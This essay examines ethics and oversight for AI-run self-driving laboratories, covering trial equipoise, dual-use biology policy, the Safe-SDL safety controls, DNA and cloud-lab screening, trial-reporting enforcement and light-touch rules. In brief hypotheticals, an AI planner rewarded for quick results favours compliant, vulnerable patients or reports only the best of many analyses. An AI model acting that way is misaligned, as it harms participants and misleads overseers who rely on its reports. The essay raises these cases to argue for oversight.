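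Randomised trials raise a further problem, because chance decides who gets which treatment. Ethicists usually answer it with equipoise, a term the commission didn't use. A trial is in equipoise if there is real uncertainty about which arm is better, so that nobody knowingly gives a patient the worse treatment. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group. If each doctor had to be uncertain, a doctor with a slight hunch could never enrol anyone.

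Interim data can end a trial's equipoise, as the excess deaths on two of the drugs did in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. If the investigators had enrolled another 750 patients in each arm for a more precise answer, they could have expected about 36 extra deaths.

### What changes when the subjects are catalysts

A catalyst can't give or refuse consent, and it is not unfair to test copper more often than zinc. Equipoise doesn't matter either, because a laboratory has no duty to the metal and can keep running a recipe it knows to be bad as a useful comparison. The same is true of the yeast in the Chalmers system, which the robots deliberately exposed to acid.

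When no one is enrolled, the main ethical reason to stop an experiment early disappears. Stopping a trial early protects its participants, but it makes the result less precise and often exaggerated. The catalyst laboratory has no participants to protect, so it can run its final test to the planned end.

With no participants, the main ethical limit on sample size also disappears. To detect a 5% improvement as reliably as a 10% one, the laboratory's final test would need about 42 batches of each recipe instead of 12. The laboratory would only have to pay for the metals and reactor time used by the 60 extra batches. In a trial, 60 extra participants would include people on the worse treatment, and a committee would ask whether the smaller difference was worth knowing about.

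Trial ethics also discourages studies that are too small, since it is hard to justify exposing people to risk in a trial that can't answer its question. An inadequate catalyst test wastes materials but wrongs nobody, so a laboratory is under less pressure to do the test properly. If other people will rely on the answer, they have to press the laboratory to test properly.

Weighing risks against benefits still makes sense for a catalyst. The risks just fall on people who never agreed to take part.

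### Who can still get hurt

Laboratory staff are the most obvious group to protect. The catalyst search uses hydrogen under pressure, which can explode if it leaks. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, lists several kinds of reported incident. AI-recommended conditions have produced more heat than the equipment could handle, robots have collided with objects, and misidentified materials have led to incompatible mixtures.

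Neighbours are at risk if a toxic gas or an infectious organism escapes. Animals are at risk if the campaign tests its candidates on them. A product that passed its tests may still harm customers, as when a battery works well for a year and then catches fire.

The largest group is everyone whom a third party might harm using the campaign's results. Dual-use research produces results or products that people could use to cause serious harm as well as good. A laboratory can complete such research without an accident and still publish a method that helps someone else hurt many people.

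Research ethics has already had to consider people who were not enrolled in a study. Starting in 1975, the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from men in the Tuskegee study, according to *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US Department of Health and Human Services. SACHRP found that the federal criteria for approving a study mention only risks to its subjects. Many review boards consider risks to other people anyway, and SACHRP recommended that all boards do so when the risk is more than minimal. It also recommended that they rely on more specialised committees where these exist.

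### The risk that review boards set aside

In the United States, an ethics committee for research on people is called an institutional review board. Most of these boards work under the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the HHS version, a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for.

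SACHRP defends this boundary by asking how directly a harm follows from a study. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The results could stigmatise the families, a direct effect that a board should try to prevent. The results might also lead a government to put such families under surveillance, but that would depend on many later decisions, so the board should not consider it.

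This is sensible for most research. Review board members are poor at forecasting politics, and without the exclusion they could block a sound study because they disliked a policy that might follow from it.

But the same paragraph of the rule requires the board to weigh the risks to subjects against the importance of the knowledge that the study should produce. The board therefore counts new knowledge as a benefit if people might use it well, but ignores the possibility that they might misuse it, which is usually the most serious risk in dual-use research. A laboratory that copied trial ethics faithfully would leave that risk out of its review.

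The exclusion of long-range harm from board review doesn't follow from the Belmont principles. The Belmont Report recognises that research can affect society at large, and says that members of society must consider the longer-term risks of new knowledge as well as its benefits. Federal regulators gave review boards a narrower job and left long-range harm to others.

### Who does review these risks?

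Several other bodies cover parts of the gap. Their legal status in the United States in late 2026 varies a good deal.

| Body | What it reviews | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | Work with engineered genetic material and other biological hazards, including risks to staff, the public, farming and the environment | Compulsory for engineered genetic material at institutions that receive funding for such work from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
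| Animal-care committee | Experiments on live animals | Compulsory by law for some species, but not for rats and mice bred for research; a condition of federal health funding for all vertebrates |
| Dual-use review | Life sciences research that could produce especially dangerous biological agents | A condition of federal funding under a policy of July 2026 |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Orders for custom-made DNA, and the customers who place them | Largely voluntary |

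None of these would review the catalyst search. Its staff would depend on workplace safety law for protection, which applies to private employers regardless of who funds the research.

Animal-care committees again impose an ethical limit on sample size. They require researchers to justify the number of animals they plan to use and to consider alternatives to painful procedures. An AI planner that decides after each round how many more mice to use can't give a number in advance, but its laboratory can commit to a maximum.

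The most recent change is to the rules on dual-use research. On 28 July 2026, NIH announced a government-wide policy that replaces the 2024 policy, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, with serious consequences for society. Borderline projects get extra review, including by an independent body. Agencies have up to 120 days to issue detailed guidance, so some questions may stay open until November.

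The earlier policy relied mainly on lists of organisms. The new one potentially applies to any biological agent, which suits AI-planned research because no list can include an organism that a planner hasn't designed yet. But the new policy is vague. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could turn out either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. All 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 remain paused, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

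If experts can't tell whether an experiment falls under the policy, a laboratory will struggle to write a rule that its software can apply. The laboratory would have to send many doubtful cases to people, which would slow the campaign.

The policy also largely exempts research that stays on a computer. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) explains that the policy applies to computational work that results in a dangerous biological agent. Purely computational work is otherwise allowed, unless it involves certain foreign entities. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

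An AI planner can therefore design almost anything without triggering the policy, and the critical moment is just before a machine makes it. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* that screening at this point is still largely voluntary. Companies that make DNA to order do much of this screening. They compare orders with sequences from known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, but they usually don't know which campaign an order belongs to.

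Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, have a similar weakness. Someone can design an experiment in one country and have robots carry it out in another. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a proposal for these laboratories to check their customers' identities and form a security consortium, modelled on the DNA companies' self-regulation. Self-regulation is quicker to set up than a law, but it leaves out any company that declines to join.

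Privately funded research is another gap. Institutions that receive federal funding have to monitor some of their privately funded work, but extending the policy to all private research would take an act of Congress, as Huxiu notes. A company that takes no federal money can therefore avoid the policy, although it would still need to register with the government before handling certain listed pathogens and toxins. This gap matters more as the field becomes commercial. Lila Sciences, for example, has raised roughly half a billion dollars to build robotic laboratories.

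### Can a committee approve experiments nobody has thought of?

Review committees mostly assess work that someone has already described. When the hypotheses aren't fixed in advance, the experiment that most needs review may not have been planned yet when the committee meets.

The Common Rule covers a similar situation, in which researchers apply for a grant before they have definite plans to involve people. An agency can award the money without a board's approval, but the researchers can't involve anyone until a board has approved the specific project. This works because the researchers can wait a few weeks for approval, but a fast campaign can't wait that long before every experiment.

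A committee could instead approve a space of possible experiments. The catalyst search allowed about 65 million recipes made from 20 metals. Nobody could review them all, but if the dangerous reactions involve only two metals at a time, a chemist has 190 pairs to check. Checking every set of three would add 1,140 reviews. If the planner proposes a new metal, the chemist has 20 new pairs to check, which is perhaps an afternoon's work. Because the chemist checks for what makes a recipe dangerous, the review also covers recipes that nobody has thought of.

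It works less well in biology, where harmless parts can be harmful in combination and it is hard to predict which combinations matter. The 2026 policy applies to research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the listed outcomes. A committee can usually tell from the proposal what a human researcher is seeking. An AI planner may be seeking only a faster-growing microbe and change some other property along the way. Each experiment could look routine even if the series was leading to a dangerous result. *Safe-SDL* similarly argues that once AI systems generate their own hypotheses, safety review must cover whole research programmes as well as single experiments.

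One solution is an approval that expires under stated conditions. For example, a biosafety committee could approve a campaign on baker's yeast that may change any of 300 named yeast genes. The approval would lapse if the planner proposed a gene from another organism, or if a strain survived the disinfectant used to destroy it. The committee would only need to foresee signs that the experiments were becoming unfamiliar, not every experiment. It could still miss a change that the laboratory doesn't measure.

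This isn't enough for actions that can't be undone. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, like King, would give an AI agent less autonomy over risky or irreversible actions. By that standard, each experiment with a dangerous infectious organism needs its own review by a person, even if the campaign has to wait. The yeast campaign can go ahead on a general approval because the results of its likely mistakes can be thrown away.

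### Safe-SDL's operating limits

An approved space protects people only if the robots stay inside it. *Safe-SDL* proposes to enforce this with an operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars. A car's domain might be dry motorways in daylight. A laboratory's domain is a set of limits on temperatures, pressures, the positions of robot arms, which chemicals may meet, and the order of steps. If x describes the state of the whole laboratory, every limit takes the form

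c(x) ≤ 0

and the laboratory is inside its domain when all of them hold.

A simple switch can cut the power when a reactor reaches its limit, but some reactions go on heating by themselves. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds control barrier functions, which slow the equipment down as it approaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 300 °C, and let h be the number of degrees remaining. The controller then enforces

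dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ sets how cautious it is. With γ at 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 5 °C a minute at 250 °C, by 1 °C a minute at 290 °C, and not at all at 300 °C. If the planner asks for a rise of 8 °C a minute at 250 °C, the controller allows 5, because it always picks the permitted action closest to the one requested.

This guarantee is mathematical, but it assumes that the sensors are accurate and that the controller has enough influence over the reactor. If a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, no setting will keep the temperature down. *Safe-SDL* therefore has the laboratory simulate each operation first. When the planner submits a request, the software reserves the equipment, runs the simulation and compares the result with the limits. The robots act only after these steps, and sensors then confirm that the outcome matches the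 request.

In the paper's main example, a planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would shoot up to 300 °C, more than this reactor can handle, so the software rejects the plan. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts.

*Safe-SDL* borrows this procedure from databases, which can reverse a transaction that fails halfway. A laboratory can't always reverse a failed experiment, because some steps, such as mixing two chemicals, can't be undone. Safety therefore depends mostly on the checks made before the robots act, and those checks rely on the simulation correctly predicting a reaction that may be new.

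The evidence for the complete framework is thin. The paper relies on other researchers' benchmarks, in which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards, and on existing systems that use some of the same ideas. It presents the catalyst example as a documented case but illustrates it with a schematic timeline, and it leaves results from deployment to future versions. The benchmarks are a good reason not to trust a language model with safety decisions, but they don't show that these controls would catch its mistakes. To find out, a laboratory could submit a mixture of safe and unsafe requests and count how many of each the software refused. The paper recommends measuring, among other things, the share of safe operations that a system wrongly flags.

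Even if the controls work perfectly, they mainly protect people in and near the building. *Safe-SDL* also proposes lists of permitted materials and a block on making controlled substances. These would help against known threats even if someone had tricked the planner, but a harmful substance that nobody has made before won't be on a list of banned ones. Limits on temperature and pressure don't affect what happens after a laboratory publishes its method.

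### When the campaign experiments on people

Some campaigns do have human participants. Suppose a university uses federal money to test whether text messages can persuade people to take their blood-pressure tablets. An AI planner writes the messages, sends them to 10,000 patients, and uses the responses to write better ones. The full rules for research with human participants apply, even though the experiment involves no robot or reactor.

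HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through an intervention or interaction. Changing someone's environment for research is an intervention, and communicating with them is an interaction. The definition also includes people whose identifiable tissue researchers study. If a self-driving laboratory tests drugs on cells from a known patient's tumour, that patient may therefore be a human subject without ever visiting the laboratory. A review board must approve the research before it starts, unless an exemption applies.

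Consent is difficult in the text-message campaign because nobody can describe messages that the planner hasn't written yet. The Belmont commission considered a similar problem in studies that would fail if participants knew everything in advance. It allowed researchers to withhold some information if the study truly required it, any undisclosed risks were minimal, and they planned to explain everything afterwards where appropriate. By analogy, the university could tell patients that an AI system will write the messages, how many to expect, and what subjects they may cover. The board would then approve those limits, much as a chemist approves a list of metals. A message that tried to frighten patients about having a stroke would probably need separate approval.

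Equipoise and stopping rules also matter again. If one kind of message leads people to skip their tablets, the planner can't keep sending it to improve the comparison. It also can't enrol more patients than the question requires just because text messages are cheap.

Fair selection may need the most attention, because a planner could violate it without anyone intending to. If the planner can choose whom to recruit and its developers reward it for quick, clear results, it will learn to favour patients who answer promptly and do as they are told. These patients may have the fewest other sources of care. The Belmont commission warned against choosing people for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability", and a planner could detect all three in the data. The university should therefore set the recruitment rules and not let the planner change them.

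The Common Rule covers only research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so a company can run many experiments on its own customers without a review board. In 2014, researchers reported that Facebook had altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds to test whether the change affected their emotions. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, decided that its board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

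## What would make anyone follow the rules?

Facebook could run its news-feed experiment without a review board because it needed nothing that a board could withhold. A drug company, however, may not put a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application under the U.S. Code. Approval requires substantial evidence that the drug works, a standard Congress set in *Public Law 87-781* (1962). A company that changes its endpoint halfway through a trial may therefore spend years on a drug it can't sell. The FDA can decline to approve the drug without having to punish the company for poor planning.

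FDA can also stop a dangerous trial with a clinical hold. Nobody may receive the drug if the trial hasn't started, and once it has, the sponsor can't enrol anyone else and participants are expected to stop taking the drug unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety. In November, Bright Minds Biosciences (2026) announced a partial hold on its planned American trial of an epilepsy drug. FDA's main reasons were signs of toxicity in mice and too little data to justify enrolling children. The company believes the drug didn't cause the problems in the mice, but it has to satisfy FDA before the trial can go ahead.

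### How many sponsors report their results?

Sponsors must also, by law, make their trials public, but FDA has much less leverage here. A 2007 law requires them to put most trials of drugs and medical devices on a government registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. They must register a trial within 21 days of the first enrolment and submit results within a year of its primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Sponsors that don't comply can be fined up to $10,000 a day and lose federal research funding.

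Many companies and researchers don't comply with the rules for reporting trial results. In April 2026, the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under these rules had no results on the registry. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

Formal enforcement is rare. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, by the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), reports that FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The latest known letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). A sponsor that was a year late could in theory owe $3.65 million, but TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* reports that FDA had never collected a fine for missing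 results as of April. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices still showed no fines in July.

Direct threats seem to work. Acceleron, the first company to get a formal notice, had published its results behind a paywall in 2019 but added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened it with a fine. Ocugen submitted its missing results within the 30 days the FDA gave it.

Reporting rates vary enormously with the sponsor's situation:

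| Trials | Legal duty to report on ClinicalTrials.gov | Share without results there |
|---|---|---|
| Trials by 30 UK universities, overdue by World Health Organization standards (2020) | Almost none | About 90% |
| Trials very likely to fall under the US law (2026) | Yes | 29.6% |
| Trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs, after the 2007 law | Yes, and FDA had reviewed the results | 0 of 41 |

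The first row comes from *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, and the last from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The groups differ in more than their legal duties. The universities may have published some results elsewhere, and Zou and colleagues looked only at drugs that won approval, so their sample leaves out drugs that companies abandoned without applying. Only 10% of earlier trials of approved drugs had results on the registry, but it didn't accept results until 2008. Still, the table suggests that a legal duty is not enough by itself.

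People disagree about why sponsors fail to report. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing bad results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two other lawyers say sponsors may not know about the duty to report or may be concentrating on journal publication. Lawyers who advise sponsors have a reason to prefer the innocent explanation, but each explanation is probably true of some sponsors. An AI planner could prevent most of the innocent failures by filing its results automatically, but a company that wanted to hide bad results could switch off the filing.

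### Most campaigns need nobody's permission

A campaign that searches for a medicine will eventually face FDA review, but a company that finds a better catalyst can use it in its own factory that week. If a planner writes a faster program, its developers can release the program that afternoon. Other scientists can build on a published finding as soon as they read it.

Regulators do review some of these products. In the United States, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency reviews the safety of new industrial chemicals before companies manufacture them commercially, but a catalyst that works no better than the old one could pass.

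Even in medicine, reporting rules mostly don't cover early research, though safety rules apply from the first participant. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, and most were outside the 2007 law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The law exempts Phase 1 trials, which are usually the first tests of a drug in people, but FDA can still put a Phase 1 trial on hold if it is too dangerous.

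### Who could set conditions?

Without a regulator like FDA, someone else would have to control something the laboratory needs.

Funders are the obvious candidates to enforce the rules. A funder could withhold the last tenth of a grant until it receives a complete log of the campaign. A national research programme that owns a shared robotic laboratory could refuse robot time to anyone whose last log was incomplete. But companies with private money could ignore the funders. Lila Sciences, for example, could buy many robots of its own with its half a billion dollars.

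In 2005, a group of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publishing a trial, and more sponsors began to register. But Zou and colleagues note that journals followed the policy voluntarily and still published some unregistered trials. For an AI-planned campaign, a journal could ask for the raw measurements, the log and a dated plan for the confirmatory test. If A-Lab's journal had required the raw measurements, critics would not have needed to reconstruct the X-ray data from graphs. A company that wants to sell a product rather than publish a paper could avoid these requirements, and so could a scientist who posts the paper online or tries a less demanding journal.

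A cloud laboratory has more power, because it can refuse an experiment before the robots start. Besides checking who the customer is, it could require approval for hazardous work and keep its own record of every run. That record would be more convincing than the customer's, since the customer couldn't delete the failures. Anyone who owns robots could avoid these conditions, and others could split a campaign among several cloud laboratories so that none saw all of it.

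Companies that make DNA to order could go beyond screening and ask for proof that a biosafety committee has approved the project. But they have no influence over a search for catalysts, and a biologist could avoid them by finding a supplier that doesn't screen or buying a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA.

Insurers could refuse to cover a laboratory that has no safety switches independent of its AI system, or charge it more. They would have a reason to check for the switches, because they would have to pay if a reactor exploded. They would care less about a false discovery that never leads to an insurance claim, and with so few past accidents they would struggle to set a fair price. Governments and large universities can often cover their own losses instead of buying insurance.

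An organization that slips through one of these gaps may still be caught elsewhere. A private company that never publishes may still buy DNA and insurance, and a university that covers its own losses still applies for grants. The hardest case is a rich company that uses its own robots to develop materials and keeps the results secret. Its customers and the makers of its instruments are the main groups that could still demand anything from it.

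### The Model Hardware Standard

Instrument makers could build some rules into the equipment. The AI company Anthropic is working with a first group of laboratories and manufacturers to test the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory devices. The standard began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, an American biology institute, and Anthropic plans to make it open source.

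Most laboratory devices have their own software, and connecting them can take weeks or months. The standard gives each device a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into instructions the device can run. The driver also produces a file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits will apply. The standard works with any AI model and any device that has a programmable interface.

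A driver is a good place for a safety limit because every command sent through it has to stay within that limit. This matters most when an agent isn't watching each step. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude learned to align a laser by adjusting it and looking at the result through a camera. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. If a similar script contained a dangerous setting, a limit in the driver could still block it.

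The driver could also record every command, which would help an auditor check a laboratory's log for missing experiments. But it couldn't be used to check whether a campaign's conclusions were sound. A driver can detect that a heater is at 250 °C, but not that the planner analysed the results in twenty ways and reported the best one.

A laboratory could avoid the standard by using older software or writing its own driver. Users also supply some of the information about their devices, so someone else would need to control the limits that protect neighbours. An AI can misread physical problems too. Claude treated errors as software bugs until researchers at the drug company Genentech helped it understand that foam in its protein samples was causing them.

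The standard may also increase the need for rules. Anthropic says the standard cuts the work of connecting devices to hours or minutes, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to run one type of experiment about three times as fast. Anthropic sells the AI models that would run these experiments, so it benefits if laboratories adopt the standard quickly. The company plans to develop safety tests with its partners before releasing the standard openly.

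Manufacturers including Tecan and Universal Robots are adding support or plan to. A public body could write similar rules with less of a commercial interest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is working on instrument control and data management for self-driving laboratories, according to its *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem*. Laboratories can choose not to use such a standard unless a funder, insurer or law requires it.

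### When the experimenter decides how much data to collect

Anyone who approves results, whether a regulator or a buyer, wants good products to pass and bad ones to fail. But the experimenter pays for the data and wants a favourable answer, so it will keep collecting data only as long as that seems profitable.

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models this as a game between a drug developer and a regulator, neither of whom knows how well the drug works. The developer picks the size of a trial, pays for it and shows the regulator the result, then either runs another trial or gives up. As in POPPER, the regulator converts each result into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. It approves the drug if the product reaches 20, so a drug that doesn't meet the standard has at most a 5% chance of approval, whatever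 sample sizes the developer chooses.

In their main example, an antibiotic has to cure more than half of patients. If X patients out of n recover, the e-value is

exp(X − 0.6201n)

If 128 of 200 patients recover, the e-value is about 53, which is enough for approval. If only 125 recover, the e-value is about 2.7, and the developer has to decide whether to pay for a second trial. A second trial of 200 patients would then need 127 recoveries for approval.

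The simulated antibiotic's true cure rate is 65%, so a single trial of 200 patients would win approval about 64% of the time. But that trial costs roughly $62 million, and approval is worth only $240 million to the developer. After an unlucky first trial, the developer may reasonably give up on a drug that works. The regulator can discourage this by promising to repay part of the developer's costs if the drug is approved.

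When approval was worth $2 billion to society, the best subsidy was 10.8% of the developer's costs. It raised the benefit to society, after paying the subsidy, by about 5.5% and made the developer about 22% less likely to quit. Letting the developer collect data in stages, through up to four trials of 200 patients, made a bigger difference. It raised the benefit by more than 35% compared with allowing only a single trial of up to 800, even when the single trial also had the best possible subsidy.

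The model assumes that the developer calculates its prospects correctly and that the regulator knows how much approval is worth to the developer. It leaves out the time trials take, and its main version covers only whether the drug works. The 35% figure comes from a simulated drug that worked, so it doesn't show what would happen across all drugs.

The approval rule could suit AI-planned campaigns because a buyer could let the laboratory choose how many batches to test without losing control of the error rate. But it works only if the laboratory reports every result. Many trial sponsors don't do that even when the law requires it, so the buyer would need a log from a cloud laboratory or some other record that the seller couldn't edit.

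Another difficulty is that the threshold for passing has to be stricter when a test is cheaper or its reward is larger. Suppose a drug developer knows its antibiotic is useless. A 5% chance of earning $240 million is worth $12 million, but even the smallest trial in the model costs about $49 million, so the developer has no reason to run one. Now suppose a catalyst laboratory can run a confirmatory test for $10,000 and will earn $1 million if it passes. A 5% chance is worth up to $50,000, so testing a useless catalyst could be profitable. To prevent this, the buyer would have to keep the chance of a false pass below 1%, which means requiring an e-value above 100.

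### The case against importing trial rules

Trial rules would greatly slow campaigns down. In the United Kingdom, automatic approval of a lower-risk trial takes 14 days. If a regulator had taken that long to approve each of the six rounds in the GPT-5 and Ginkgo campaign, it would have added 12 weeks to the six months the campaign took. A single approval would have taken 28 times as long as PoLARIS's 12-hour campaign.

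Writing justifications also costs money, and drug makers complained mainly that the E20 draft calls for too many. EFPIA, their European trade association, argues in EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026) that this gives regulators plenty of opportunities to object. EFPIA also opposes extra simulations and paperwork for familiar designs, such as a trial that stops early if the drug doesn't seem to work.

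EFPIA also asks why fixed designs need less justification. A trial without interim analyses may keep giving people an ineffective drug long after the data could have shown that it doesn't work. Ordinary designs also have their own biases, EFPIA points out. For example, the largest of many estimates tends to be too high. This is a good argument, even though drug makers would save money if regulators accepted it. A laboratory that tests 1,000 catalysts in a fixed order and reports the best one will exaggerate its result too. If only AI-planned searches needed permission, laboratories might go back to fixed searches that use more material and find less.

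Small organisations would suffer most. Eglovitch reports that ACRO, the trial contractors' association, told EMA that the draft underestimates how hard it is for small and medium-sized firms to compare several possible designs. A large company can employ people to write justifications, but a university group with two robots and three students would have to take time from its research to write them. Strict rules might also push campaigns towards countries or cloud laboratories with looser requirements.

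### Light rules that get stricter

These are strong arguments against treating every campaign like a confirmatory trial, but a campaign can still follow some of the rules. ACRO itself asks for the work of comparing designs to be proportionate to an adaptation's "scale and impact". A campaign's requirements could depend on how dangerous the experiments are and how much other people will rely on the results. The following scheme is an invented example.

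| Situation | Requirement | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| The results stay inside the laboratory | An automatic log of every run | Funder or owner of shared equipment |
| The laboratory publishes a claim or sells a product based on it | A confirmatory test with a dated plan, and publication of the result either way | Journal or buyer |
| A false claim could injure people | Confirmation by a second laboratory | Buyer, insurer or safety regulator |
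| The experiment itself could injure people | Approval before the robots start | Specialist committee, cloud laboratory or DNA supplier |

Most campaigns would need only the log, which software can produce at almost no cost. The extra work would start when someone else wanted to use the result. The last requirement would apply whatever happened to the results, just as the FDA can stop a dangerous Phase 1 trial even though the law doesn't require its results to be reported.

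A laboratory would be tempted to call its work exploratory for as long as possible. Other people might also start relying on a preliminary result without asking, as happened when a review article repeated A-Lab's original count of new materials. So whoever wants to rely on the result should check that the confirmatory test exists. A battery manufacturer can write this into its contract and refuse to pay until it sees the test. It has good reason to, because it would have to replace the faulty batteries.

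Neighbours have no contract with the laboratory, so they can't protect themselves in this way. If a privately funded company runs dangerous experiments on its own robots, the cloud laboratories and funders in the table can't make it follow the rules either. Requirements for dangerous experiments therefore need to be law, with inspectors who can stop the work.
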